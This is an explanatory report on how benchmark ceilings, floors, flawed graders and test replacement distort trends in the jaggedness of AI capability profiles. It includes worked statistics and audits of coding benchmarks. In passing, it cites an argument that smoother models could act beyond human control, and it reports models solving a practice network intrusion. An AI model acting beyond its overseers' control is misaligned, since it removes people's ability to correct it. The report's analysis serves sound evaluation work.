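# How benchmark ceilings and test replacement distort trends in the unevenness of AI capabilities

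## Capability profiles, test scores and what convergence would mean

The same AI model can solve research-level mathematics and fall short on ordinary professional work, an unevenness researchers call *jaggedness*. Whether jaggedness grows or shrinks as models improve is unresolved, and people usually try to answer the question from test scores. However, the tests themselves distort the trend. Once strong models approach a test's maximum score, further progress hardly shows, so a strong domain seems to stand still while a weaker one closes in on it. When a harder test is introduced, scores drop and the gap opens again, even though the models haven't changed.

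A *benchmark* is a test made up of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. A *domain* is a field of ability, such as mathematics, coding or visual reasoning. The *test portfolio* is the set of benchmarks people use for comparisons at a given date. A *capability profile* is one model's measured performance across several domains. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses "capability profile" in much the same sense.

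GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a very uneven profile. The scores below come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol is the company's earlier leading model.

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 |
| SRE-Bench | Reverse engineering of software | 55.9% | 88.0% | 32.1 |
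| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 |
| GeneBench Pro | Science and health | 32.3% | 37.1% | 4.8 |

The *spread* of a profile is how far apart its domain scores are, and its value depends on how it is measured. Astra's spread is 60.5 points from best score to worst, or 24.4 points as a standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the profile's average. A more jagged profile has a larger spread, and *convergence* is a fall in spread from earlier models to later ones.

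These percentages are not in the same unit. Nobody can tell just from a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench whether the model is weak or the test is hard. Morris and colleagues address this by restating scores relative to human performance. Their "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of the restated scores.

The choice of test also affects how uneven a model's capabilities appear. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected the result, so it built another version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0%. Replacing the older version with the newer one moves cybersecurity in Astra's profile from about level with mathematics to 58.6 points below it.

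A capability profile holds only for the conditions under which the model was tested, including the software that connects the model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games through a minimal interface common to all developers, and 99.9% through an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

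### Ceilings, floors and the response curve

The *ceiling* of a test is the highest score it can register. It often lies below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key, and even a perfect model would lose marks on them. The *floor* is the lowest score, which is zero on many tests but about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, where blind guessing earns that much. *Headroom* is the distance between the best current score and the ceiling. (Morris and colleagues also write of a "floor", but they mean a model's baseline of general ability, which is a property of the model and not of any test.)

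Scores on the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests have bunched near both the ceiling and the floor. In ARC Prize's *Results*, ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic share the highest score on ARC-AGI-1, exactly 98.5%. Two of them, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6.2, score 35% and 100% respectively on the harder ARC-AGI-3. Such bunching is typical of *saturation*, which occurs when a test's top models score so near the ceiling that statistics cannot separate them. R&D World reported that when ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%, with the best at 0.50%. Scores that close to zero are no more useful for ranking models than scores at the ceiling.

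Between floor and ceiling, scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. The usual formula is the logistic function:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

*Ability* is a latent quantity, which statisticians can't observe directly and instead infer from a model's scores on tests of different difficulty. A test's *difficulty* is the ability at which a model scores 50%. Its *discrimination*, *a*, sets how steeply the score rises as ability passes that point. The exponential function is written as exp, and the formula keeps the score between 0 and 1.

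On a test with *a* equal to 1, a model whose ability exactly matches the difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of ability raises its score by 23 points, to 73%. A model that starts 3 units above the difficulty scores 95%, and the same extra unit adds only 3 points, for a score of 98%. The curve is symmetrical, so a model that climbs from 4 units below the difficulty to 3 units below also gains just 3 points, from 2% to 5%. The slope of the curve at any score is *a* × score × (1 − score), which peaks at a score of 50% and falls to less than a fifth of that peak by 95%.

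Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses curves of this kind in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It fits one to the results on each benchmark and combines the benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. It warns that near 0% and 100%, models of widely different ability get similar scores. To reduce noise, it scores a model in a domain only if the model gets between 5% and 95% on at least two of that domain's benchmarks.

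The units of the index are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put Astra at 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. A mathematics score of 170 means Astra does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with an overall score of 170. Astra's FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench results are almost 40 percentage points apart. On the index, its mathematics and software engineering scores are 6 points apart, nearly a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The two figures use different sets of tests as well as different units, and neither is the single correct measure of how uneven Astra's capabilities are.

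### Spread between models and spread between domains

Much of what people write about convergence in AI concerns differences between models rather than unevenness within a model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that model performance is converging at the frontier. Its main evidence is the Arena, a leaderboard that turns human votes between models into chess-style ratings. The top four models spanned roughly 97 points in the previous year's edition and fewer than 25 in March 2026. This comparison uses one overall rating per model from a single test, so it can't show whether any model has become less uneven.

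Supporting a claim about jaggedness requires comparing one model's scores across domains, which means reading down a column of the table above, not along a row. Stanford HAI's example of jaggedness is that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the top model on ClockBench read analog clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. Strictly speaking, this pair is not a capability profile, because the two results may come from different systems.

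The spread between models can be small even when the spread across tests is large, because rival models can share the same strengths and weaknesses. On professional tests in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, Stanford HAI found that scores ranged from 60% to 90%, but as little as 3 percentage points separated the top 15 models on each test.

### Two senses of convergence

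Even with the right measure of spread, "the domains are converging" can mean either that the gap between them is shrinking or that the weak domain is improving at a faster rate. People conflate these two claims, but an example in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows how they differ. Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are things the model knows, and the planks between them sag more the longer the span. If one span is 2 metres long and another is 8, doubling the density of pylons shortens them to 1 and 4. The difference between the spans has halved, from 6 metres to 3, but the long one is still four times as long as the short one, and neither has improved faster than the other. Gans uses this to illustrate scaling in general, in which reliability rises but the shape of the unevenness stays the same.

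The gap between two scores can widen even when the lower score grows faster in proportion. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the AutomationBench score more than doubled while the SRE-Bench score rose by a little over half, yet the gap between them widened from 37.8 points to 46.6. If FrontierMath replaces SRE-Bench, the gap narrows from 64.9 points to 56.2. But Sol had already scored 83.0% on FrontierMath, so Astra could gain at most 17 points there, while its AutomationBench score rose by 23.3. The gap therefore had to shrink, however much better Astra had become at mathematics.

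Whether capabilities appear to converge can also depend on the measure of spread. Across all five tests in the table, the gap between the best and worst scores fell from 64.9 points to 60.5, which looks like convergence, but the standard deviation rose from 22.4 to 24.4, which looks like divergence. Without GeneBench Pro, the standard deviation falls too, from 24.0 to 22.6. Two models and five tests are far too few to establish a trend.

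We cannot infer how much a model improved in one domain from its gain on an average over domains. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the firm's general index but no higher on its index for coding agents.

For forecasting, the rate of improvement is probably the more useful sense, provided it measures gains in ability. Percentage-point gains are a poor substitute when the score is 50% in one domain and 95% in the other.

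### Why the answer matters

If capability profiles are becoming more even, forecasters should expect weak domains to catch up soon. Some weaknesses have disappeared quickly, but others have lasted. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models took six months to go from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. By contrast, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that top Epoch AI's capabilities index, on real tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

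Morris and colleagues hypothesise that jagged systems tend to complement human workers, who keep an advantage wherever the AI is weak. They suspect that a smoother system might have little effect on the labour market until it becomes cheaper than people, and then replace them rapidly across whole jobs.

If profiles stay jagged, a model can develop a dangerous strength well before it becomes generally competent. Cybersecurity already looks something like this. GPT-6 Astra scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, but OpenAI judged that it meets the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in OpenAI's own safety framework. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards off, on a practice company network in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in, and both models solved it (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

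Coey (2026) argues in *On Jaggedness* that judging AI by what it does worst is less cautious than it seems when jaggedness is high, because worst-case performance is a lagging indicator. By the time it matches human performance, average and best-case performance are far above the human level. Morris and colleagues point out that a smooth model arguably poses a greater danger of acting beyond human control, since a jagged specialist still needs people to bridge its gaps.

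Ceilings skew measurement errors in one direction because they hide progress where models are strongest, which may be where people most need to see it. For example, no future model can score higher than Astra did on ExploitBench.

Published answers disagree. Coey holds that the gap between best and worst performance is growing, while in a two-test illustration by Morris and colleagues, Google's Gemini becomes smoother from one version to the next. To separate real change from an *artifact*, a trend that comes from the tests or the scale and not from the models, an analyst first has to find the tests that are at their ceiling and compute how far those ceilings have narrowed the measured gap between domains. The analyst then traces which tests replaced which, and when, and links the old and new ones on a common scale. That scale also has to be checked, since it can create a trend where none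 exists. Only then is it worth judging whether a claim of convergence or growing jaggedness holds up.

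## Finding the tests that are at their ceiling

A high score doesn't prove that a test is at its ceiling. If the best model scores 90%, it has 10 points left to gain on a test with a flawless answer key, but almost none on a test where a tenth of the key is wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, argues that no single raw score marks saturation, because saturation depends on which models are compared, how people run the test and how uncertain the scores are. An analyst has to find out whether the best models' scores differ by more than chance, and how far the best score is below what a perfect model would get.

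### The saturation index

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) accounts for chance with an index between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means the top models' scores are so close that chance could easily explain the differences. Take, for example, a test of 1,000 questions on which the best model scores 93% and the fifth-best 90%.

1. Subtract the fifth-best score from the best. The gap is 3 points, or 0.03.
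2. Estimate the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of its chance variation. For a single score *s*, the squared error is *s* × (1 − *s*) / *n*, where *n* is the effective number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues set *n* to the square root of the actual number, so 1,000 questions count as about 31.6. Adding the squared errors of the two scores and taking the square root gives 0.070, or 7 points.
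3. Divide the gap by its standard error. The result, which the authors call the normalized range, is *R* = 0.03 / 0.070 = 0.43.
4. Compute the index as exp(−*R*²), which is 0.83.

The results fall into five bins: very low (under 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) and very high. The example is in the high bin.

That verdict depends almost entirely on the square root in the second step. If all 1,000 questions count, the standard error falls to 1.2 points, *R* rises to 2.4 and the index drops to 0.003, which is "very low". Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their tests range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny errors and hardly ever look saturated. The square root makes tests of such different sizes easier to compare, but the usual calculation of sampling error for 1,000 independent questions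 uses all 1,000, and by that calculation a gap of 3 points is more than chance would normally produce.

The paper's sensitivity analysis shows the same problem. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in the same bin when the index counts every question, and only 48.3% do when it uses the top three models instead of the top five. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is much more stable, with rank correlations of about 0.9. The index is therefore useful for ranking tests, but its bin labels mean little on their own.

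Akhtar and colleagues work through five benchmarks in detail. In the table, the last column applies their formula with every question counted.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with all questions counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
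| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

By convention, a gap is distinguishable from chance if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Even with all questions counted, the gaps on LiveBench and MATH-500 are only 0.6 and 1.4 standard errors. The gaps on the other three tests are well above the threshold, including the one on LiveCodeBench, whose published label is "high". It seems safest to say that a test no longer separates its top models only when both calculations agree.

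An analyst who has results for each question can do better than either. The formula treats the two scores as independent, but both models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. If the fifth model in the example misses every question that the best one misses, plus 30 more, the standard error of the gap is only about half a point.

### Saturation and stagnation

Top models' scores can also cluster well below a test's ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues call this *stagnation* and reserve *saturation* for clusters near the ceiling. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the top five scores run from 98.2% to 99.2%, which is saturation. On LiveBench, a general test with regularly updated questions, the top scores cluster around 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues interpret as stagnation.

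The index doesn't distinguish benchmarks at their ceiling from stagnated ones, because its formula doesn't include the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far instead, so the best model always counts as being at the ceiling. Their counts of "saturated" benchmarks therefore include stagnated ones.

The difference matters for trends because scores on a stagnated test can still rise when a better model appears. In conference slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first ARC-AGI test as an example of stagnation that a breakthrough can end. That test has since reached its ceiling. Ten entries are tied at the top, so the gap between first and fifth is zero and the index is exactly 1.

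Conversely, a test can still rank today's models but have almost no room to record progress. On a test with 10,000 questions, scores of 99% and 98% are clearly different when every question counts, but no later model can beat the higher score by more than one point.

### Results for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks. They took most of their candidates from 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept the benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports. They added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties and its top five scores on public leaderboards.

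Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high index, and 14 of those were very high. That share, nearly half, is rough and specific to one version of the formula, because benchmarks easily change bins. The study also leaves out tests with images, so it offers no evidence about visual reasoning, which capability profiles often include.

Older tests were somewhat more saturated, but the differences were not statistically significant. The mean index was 0.51 for benchmarks less than two years old, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for those more than five years old. In a regression that combined many properties, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of questions comes at least partly from the index's formula, which gives larger tests smaller errors and therefore a lower index for the same gap.

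Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public tests and private ones, whose questions are kept secret, and rejected the idea that public tests saturate faster. But only four of the 60 tests were private, and a comparison that small could easily miss a real benefit from secrecy, so the question is better treated as open.

Any judgment about whether a test is at its ceiling also goes out of date. Many leaderboards omit new models, as the authors acknowledge, and scores can climb quickly. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An analyst studying a trend therefore has to repeat the check for each date in it.

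### Ceilings below 100%

A test's *effective ceiling* is the score a perfect model would get with any faulty questions included. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. These included wrong answers and ambiguous questions, along with problems that don't lower the ceiling, such as test questions leaked into training data.

In coding tests, the grader is usually a program, and it can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from real software projects. A model gets the project's code and a description of a fault, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes tests that the model can't see. Software engineers screened the tasks for fairness when OpenAI created this version in 2024.

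By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that about 82 of these tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws. In one, the hidden tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the task description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another task describes one bug, but its tests check fixes for three.

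If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the effective ceiling would be 83.6%, leaving the best score of 80.9% less than 3 points of headroom rather than 19. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes another audit, in which a tool called PAIChecker found that in 13.6% of all Verified tasks, the original code change doesn't match the description. Counting those tasks as impossible would give a similar ceiling of 86.4%.

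Yet a later model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, scored well above both figures. A reference page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench*, lists it at 93.9%. To reach that score, the model must have passed more than 50 of the 82 flawed tasks on average, even if it solved every sound one.

Some models may pass flawed tasks because they have seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter missing from the description, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI also got models from three developers, including its own, to reproduce details of certain tasks or their solutions from memory. This doesn't prove that Mythos Preview relied on memory, since a strong model might also guess what the hidden tests require. But an audit estimates the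 ceiling for a model that has only the information in the task, so a score above that ceiling may reflect something other than coding ability.

Graders also make the opposite mistake and accept bad work. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that stronger tests rejected 19.8% of 11,041 passing fixes from the 30 leading entries on SWE-bench Verified. *TestJack* (2026) describes an audit of individual runs that lowered a pass rate on the same benchmark from 80.5% to 74.4%, a much smaller correction. The true error rate is hard to determine, partly because a stronger test can itself be too strict.

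Both kinds of mistake fit into one formula. Suppose a grader rejects a share *r* of correct solutions and accepts a share *f* of wrong ones. A model that truly solves a share *p* of the tasks then scores:

score = f + (1 − r − f) × p

If a grader rejects a fraction *r* of correct work and accepts a fraction *f* of incorrect work, the ceiling is 1 − *r* and the floor is *f*. These formulas assume that the grader is equally unreliable on every task, which real graders aren't. But they show that an analyst can't find the ceiling by subtracting all the faulty tasks from 100%, since only tasks whose graders reject correct work lower it.

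OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, which would naively put the ceiling at 70%, yet the best pass rate was already 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, which explains part of the gap. OpenAI's automated review put these at 4.1% of the benchmark, and its human reviewers put them at 9.4%. Leaving them out raises the estimated ceiling only to about 75% or 77%, so models must also be passing some of the other broken tasks.

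A more direct method is to look at why the strongest models still fail. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned version of the benchmark, ran four combinations of model and software on every task, then had a language model read the records and attribute each failure to the model or the task. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which had escaped an earlier check that only compared instructions with tests. If faulty tasks cause nearly all the remaining failures of the best models, the test is at its ceiling, whatever their score.

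### The headroom check

Audits are expensive, so a simpler calculation can serve as a first screen. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They classified a benchmark as saturated if the gap between the top score and the median model's score was less than 5% of the range of possible scores.

Only four benchmarks failed: BoolQ, IMDB, CIVICS and the stereotype section of DecodingTrust. Akhtar and colleagues found far more, 29 of 60, though the sets of benchmarks differ. The main reason is probably that Desai and colleagues included models with as few as half a billion parameters, and that about half of their models came out before October 2024. A low median keeps the gap between the top and median scores wide even when the best models have nothing left to gain. For instance, a test with a top score of 99% and a median of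 90% passes comfortably. MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from, also passed.

Failing the check is therefore good evidence that a test no longer separates models, but a test can pass and still not separate the strongest ones. An analyst who cares about the frontier can restrict the calculation to recent leading models, but should still look at the actual scores, because the gap is also small when every model does equally badly.

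### Precision question by question

A test can become imprecise for strong models well before they approach its maximum score. To detect this, researchers fit an S-shaped curve to each question, with its own difficulty and discrimination. A question gives the most information about models that have an even chance of answering it correctly, and almost none about models that are nearly certain to get it right or wrong. This *information* equals *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*), where *a* is the question's discrimination and *P* is the model's chance of answering correctly. The sum over all questions shows which levels of ability the test measures precisely.

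Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, did this for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. They used 29 models and the 513 multiple-choice questions without images. Precision peaked at an ability of −0.35 on their scale, in the range of most of the models, and fell sharply above 0, where the strongest models were. It fell there even though average accuracy on the questions they analysed was only 17%.

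The drop varied by subject. Engineering questions provided 69% of their information above an ability of 0, compared with about 41% for mathematics and for the humanities and social sciences. A single test can thus stop distinguishing between strong models sooner in one subject than in another. The engineering figure comes from only 18 questions, so it is weak evidence about engineering in general.

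These findings don't contradict the low saturation index that Akhtar and colleagues gave the same benchmark, because the index covers the whole exam and measures only whether the first- and fifth-ranked models differ. The exam may also have more room at the top than the curve suggests. Sharma and colleagues had to drop 85 questions that none of the models answered correctly, since they couldn't estimate a question's difficulty without variation in the results. Those questions are the most likely to separate stronger models later if they are sound, but they lower the ceiling if their answer keys are wrong.

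### Tests without a percentage scale

A measure with no maximum can still reach a ceiling. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's results on real tasks, so the estimate is reliable only if there are enough tasks that the model sometimes fails.

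The version of METR's test in use in early 2026 had 228 tasks. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people doing just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. METR acknowledged that the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks. In May 2026, when it added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview, it warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

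Scores on a percentage test flatten near the ceiling, whereas a time horizon estimate becomes erratic and its upper limit moves far above it. This happens because, when a model succeeds at nearly everything, the 50% point on the curve lies beyond most of the data, and a few results on long tasks can move it a great deal. On METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, only 14 of them long, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 289 minutes, with an upper limit 4.4 times the estimate. After METR expanded the set, the estimate was 320 minutes, with an upper limit 2.3 times the estimate. An upper limit that is proportionally much further from the estimate than the lower limit suggests that a test lacks hard tasks.

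METR's November 2026 update to its measurements added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, METR's account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure.

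### Checking for floors

The same checks can also flag a test where scores are near the floor, not the ceiling. On a test of 1,000 questions where the best model scores 0.5% and the fifth-best 0.1%, the saturation index is 0.92, the same as for MATH-500, but here the gap is small because the test is too hard. An analyst should therefore look at how high the scores are before drawing conclusions from how close together they are.

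On multiple-choice tests, the floor is the guessing rate. With four options and 1,000 questions, a score has to reach about 28% before it is clearly better than guessing. An average score can hide results that are no better than guessing when the number of options varies, as on Humanity's Last Exam, where some questions have two options and others as many as 21.

The grader can also cause low scores. Desai and colleagues excluded four benchmarks on which the ranking of models disagreed with earlier published results. All four accept an answer only if it matches the reference text exactly, so a model can give the right answer in the wrong format and get no credit. Reading a few transcripts is usually enough to tell whether a model couldn't do the task or just phrased its answer differently.

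Floors distort trends in the opposite direction from ceilings. If the test for a weak domain is at its floor, models can improve in that domain for some time without scoring higher. Meanwhile, scores in the stronger domains keep rising, so the capability profile looks more uneven than it is.

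## Working out how much a ceiling shrinks the gap between domains

A test can distort a comparison before it reaches its ceiling. It loses sensitivity gradually as scores rise, and the response curve shows by how much. If *p* is a model's score as a fraction, rearranging the logistic formula gives:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × (ability − difficulty)

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of the score, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. It is 0 at a score of 50%, 1 at 73%, 2 at 88% and 3 at 95%. Log-odds rise in a straight line with ability, so the curve appears only when they are turned back into percentages. Differentiating both sides yields the slope given earlier, so a small change in ability affects the score as follows:

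change in score = a × p × (1 − p) × change in ability

The factor *p* × (1 − *p*) is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.0475 at 95%, 0.0099 at 99%, and zero at 0% and 100%. A small gain in ability therefore adds about 1/25 as many points at 99% as it does at 50%.

In a hypothetical example, three successive models each have a strong domain and a weak one. Each domain's test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope *a* of 1, and each new model improves by one unit of ability in both domains.

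| Model | Ability (strong, weak) | Ability gap | Scores | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 0 | 2 | 88%, 50% | 38 points |
| Second | 3, 1 | 2 | 95%, 73% | 22 points |
| Third | 4, 2 | 2 | 98%, 88% | 10 points |

The strong domain stays 2 units ahead, but the score gap falls by almost three-quarters. In the next example, the strong domain improves three times as fast as the weak one, so the model becomes more uneven with every generation.

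| Model | Ability (strong, weak) | Ability gap | Scores | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 0 | 2 | 88%, 50% | 38 points |
| Second | 3.5, 0.5 | 3 | 97%, 62% | 35 points |
| Third | 5, 1 | 4 | 99%, 73% | 26 points |

The gap in ability doubles while the gap in scores shrinks by about a third, so anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that the domains were converging.

To keep the score gap from shrinking on tests with equal slopes, ability in the strong domain must grow faster than in the weak domain, by a factor of at least the weak domain's *p* × (1 − *p*) divided by the strong domain's. This factor rises as the strong domain approaches its ceiling. It is 2.4 when the scores are 88% and 50%, 4.4 at 95% and 73%, and 5.9 at 98% and 88%.

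Near the floor the effect is reversed, and the gap between scores widens as both domains improve. If two domains climb from floor to ceiling while staying 2 units of ability apart, the gap between their scores grows from 10 points to 22, 38 and 46, then shrinks to 38, 22 and 10. A study of the first half of that climb would report growing jaggedness, and a study of the second half would report convergence.

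### Points, log-odds and error rates

Whether the first example shows convergence depends on the unit. The table below shows the same three models measured in four ways. The ratio of error rates is the weak domain's error rate divided by the strong domain's. The last column is for a hypothetical job of 20 independent steps, each as hard as a test question, in which a single failure ruins the job.

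| Model | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds | Ratio of error rates | Gap in 20-step jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 38 | 2 | 4.2 | 8 points |
| Second | 22 | 2 | 5.7 | 38 points |
| Third | 10 | 2 | 6.6 | 62 points |

The gap between the domains shrinks in points, stays the same in log-odds and grows by the other two measures. All four results are valid because each unit measures something different.

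Percentage points are the right unit when the test is a fair sample of some body of work and every task counts the same. A firm that gives a model 100 separate tasks in each domain, and has people redo the failures, cares how many the model completes. For that firm, the third model is more even than the first, because it fails only 10 more tasks per 100 in the weak domain than in the strong one. The ceiling misleads only when someone treats the gap in points as a gap in ability.

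Log-odds work well for questions about ability, including most forecasts, as long as the logistic curve fits and the tests have the same slope. Two tests usually differ in difficulty, which shifts the log-odds gap by a fixed amount, so changes in the gap over time are informative even though its size at one date means little. Unequal slopes are a bigger problem because they can change the gap when the difference in ability stays the same. If the strong domain's test has a slope of 2 and the weak domain's has a slope of 1, one unit of progress in both domains widens the log-odds gap by 1.

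The ratio of error rates matters when failures cost money or do harm, as in work that nobody checks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on reliability, argues that many automated workflows can use a model only if people are confident that it won't fail. Going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the number of failures, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes it. But the error ratio isn't a neutral measure of ability either. In the first example it climbs towards a limit of about 7.4 while the gap in ability stays at 2, so an analyst who relied on it would report a divergence that hadn't happened.

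The two OpenAI models from the start of the report show the pattern in the second example. The gap between FrontierMath and AutomationBench narrowed in points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but it widened in log-odds from 3.1 to 4.1, and the ratio of error rates rose from 4.8 to 24.

That jump is somewhat uncertain because log-odds and error ratios both become unreliable near the ceiling, where they depend on the few questions the model still gets wrong. Some of those questions may be faulty. If Astra's true success rate on FrontierMath were 95% rather than 97.6%, the log-odds gap would be 3.3 and the error ratio 12. With a perfect score, neither measure has a finite value.

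Where an audit has estimated the ceiling and the floor, the log-odds formula can take them into account:

corrected log-odds = ln((score − floor) / (ceiling − score))

For instance, on a test with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 90%, a score of 88% has corrected log-odds of 3.8, compared with 2.0 if the ceiling were 100%. The correction is large for scores near the ceiling, which are also the most sensitive to errors in the estimated ceiling, so it's worth repeating the calculation with a slightly higher and a slightly lower ceiling.

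Measuring the gap between domains in points, log-odds or error ratios leads to the same conclusion if all three move the same way. If they don't, anyone claiming convergence needs to state which unit they used and why.

### Google DeepMind's jaggedness index

The jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues proposed in January 2026 uses yet another unit, the spread of human performance. For each test, the index takes the model's score, subtracts the human mean and divides by the human standard deviation. The result, called a *z-score*, is how many human standard deviations the model is above or below the human mean. The index then clips every z-score to a range from −*C* to *C*, with a suggested *C* of 3, and takes the standard deviation:

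z = (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation, clipped to between −3 and 3

J = standard deviation of the z-scores across all tests

A *J* of 0 means the model is equally far above or below people on every test, and Morris and colleagues call such a model smooth. With two tests, *J* is half the distance between the two z-scores.

The paper's worked example uses two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 problems. The human comparison group, which the paper describes as expert, averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is used to represent visual reasoning, and the human average on it was 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The first two rows of the table below show the paper's results for Google's Gemini models. The other two show the results of the same formula for hypothetical perfect scores.

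| Model | AIME score | Maths z-score | ARC-AGI-1 score | Visual z-score | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a perfect AIME score | 15 | 2.50 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.01 |
| Perfect on both tests | 15 | 2.50 | 100% | 1.57 | 0.47 |

The index fell by about 40% from one Gemini model to the next, which Morris and colleagues interpret as the model becoming smoother. But AIME has only 15 problems, so no model can get a maths z-score above 2.50. Once Gemini 3 Pro had scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1, the index could be no higher than 1.01, however good the model was at maths. For the index to stay at 1.50, the model would have needed more than 18 correct answers on AIME.

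To check whether a ceiling forced the gap to shrink, an analyst can replace the strong domain's later score with the highest score the test can register, leave the weak domain's score unchanged and recompute the spread. If the spread still falls, the test could only have shown convergence. The convergence may still be real, but the direction of the trend is no evidence about the strong domain.

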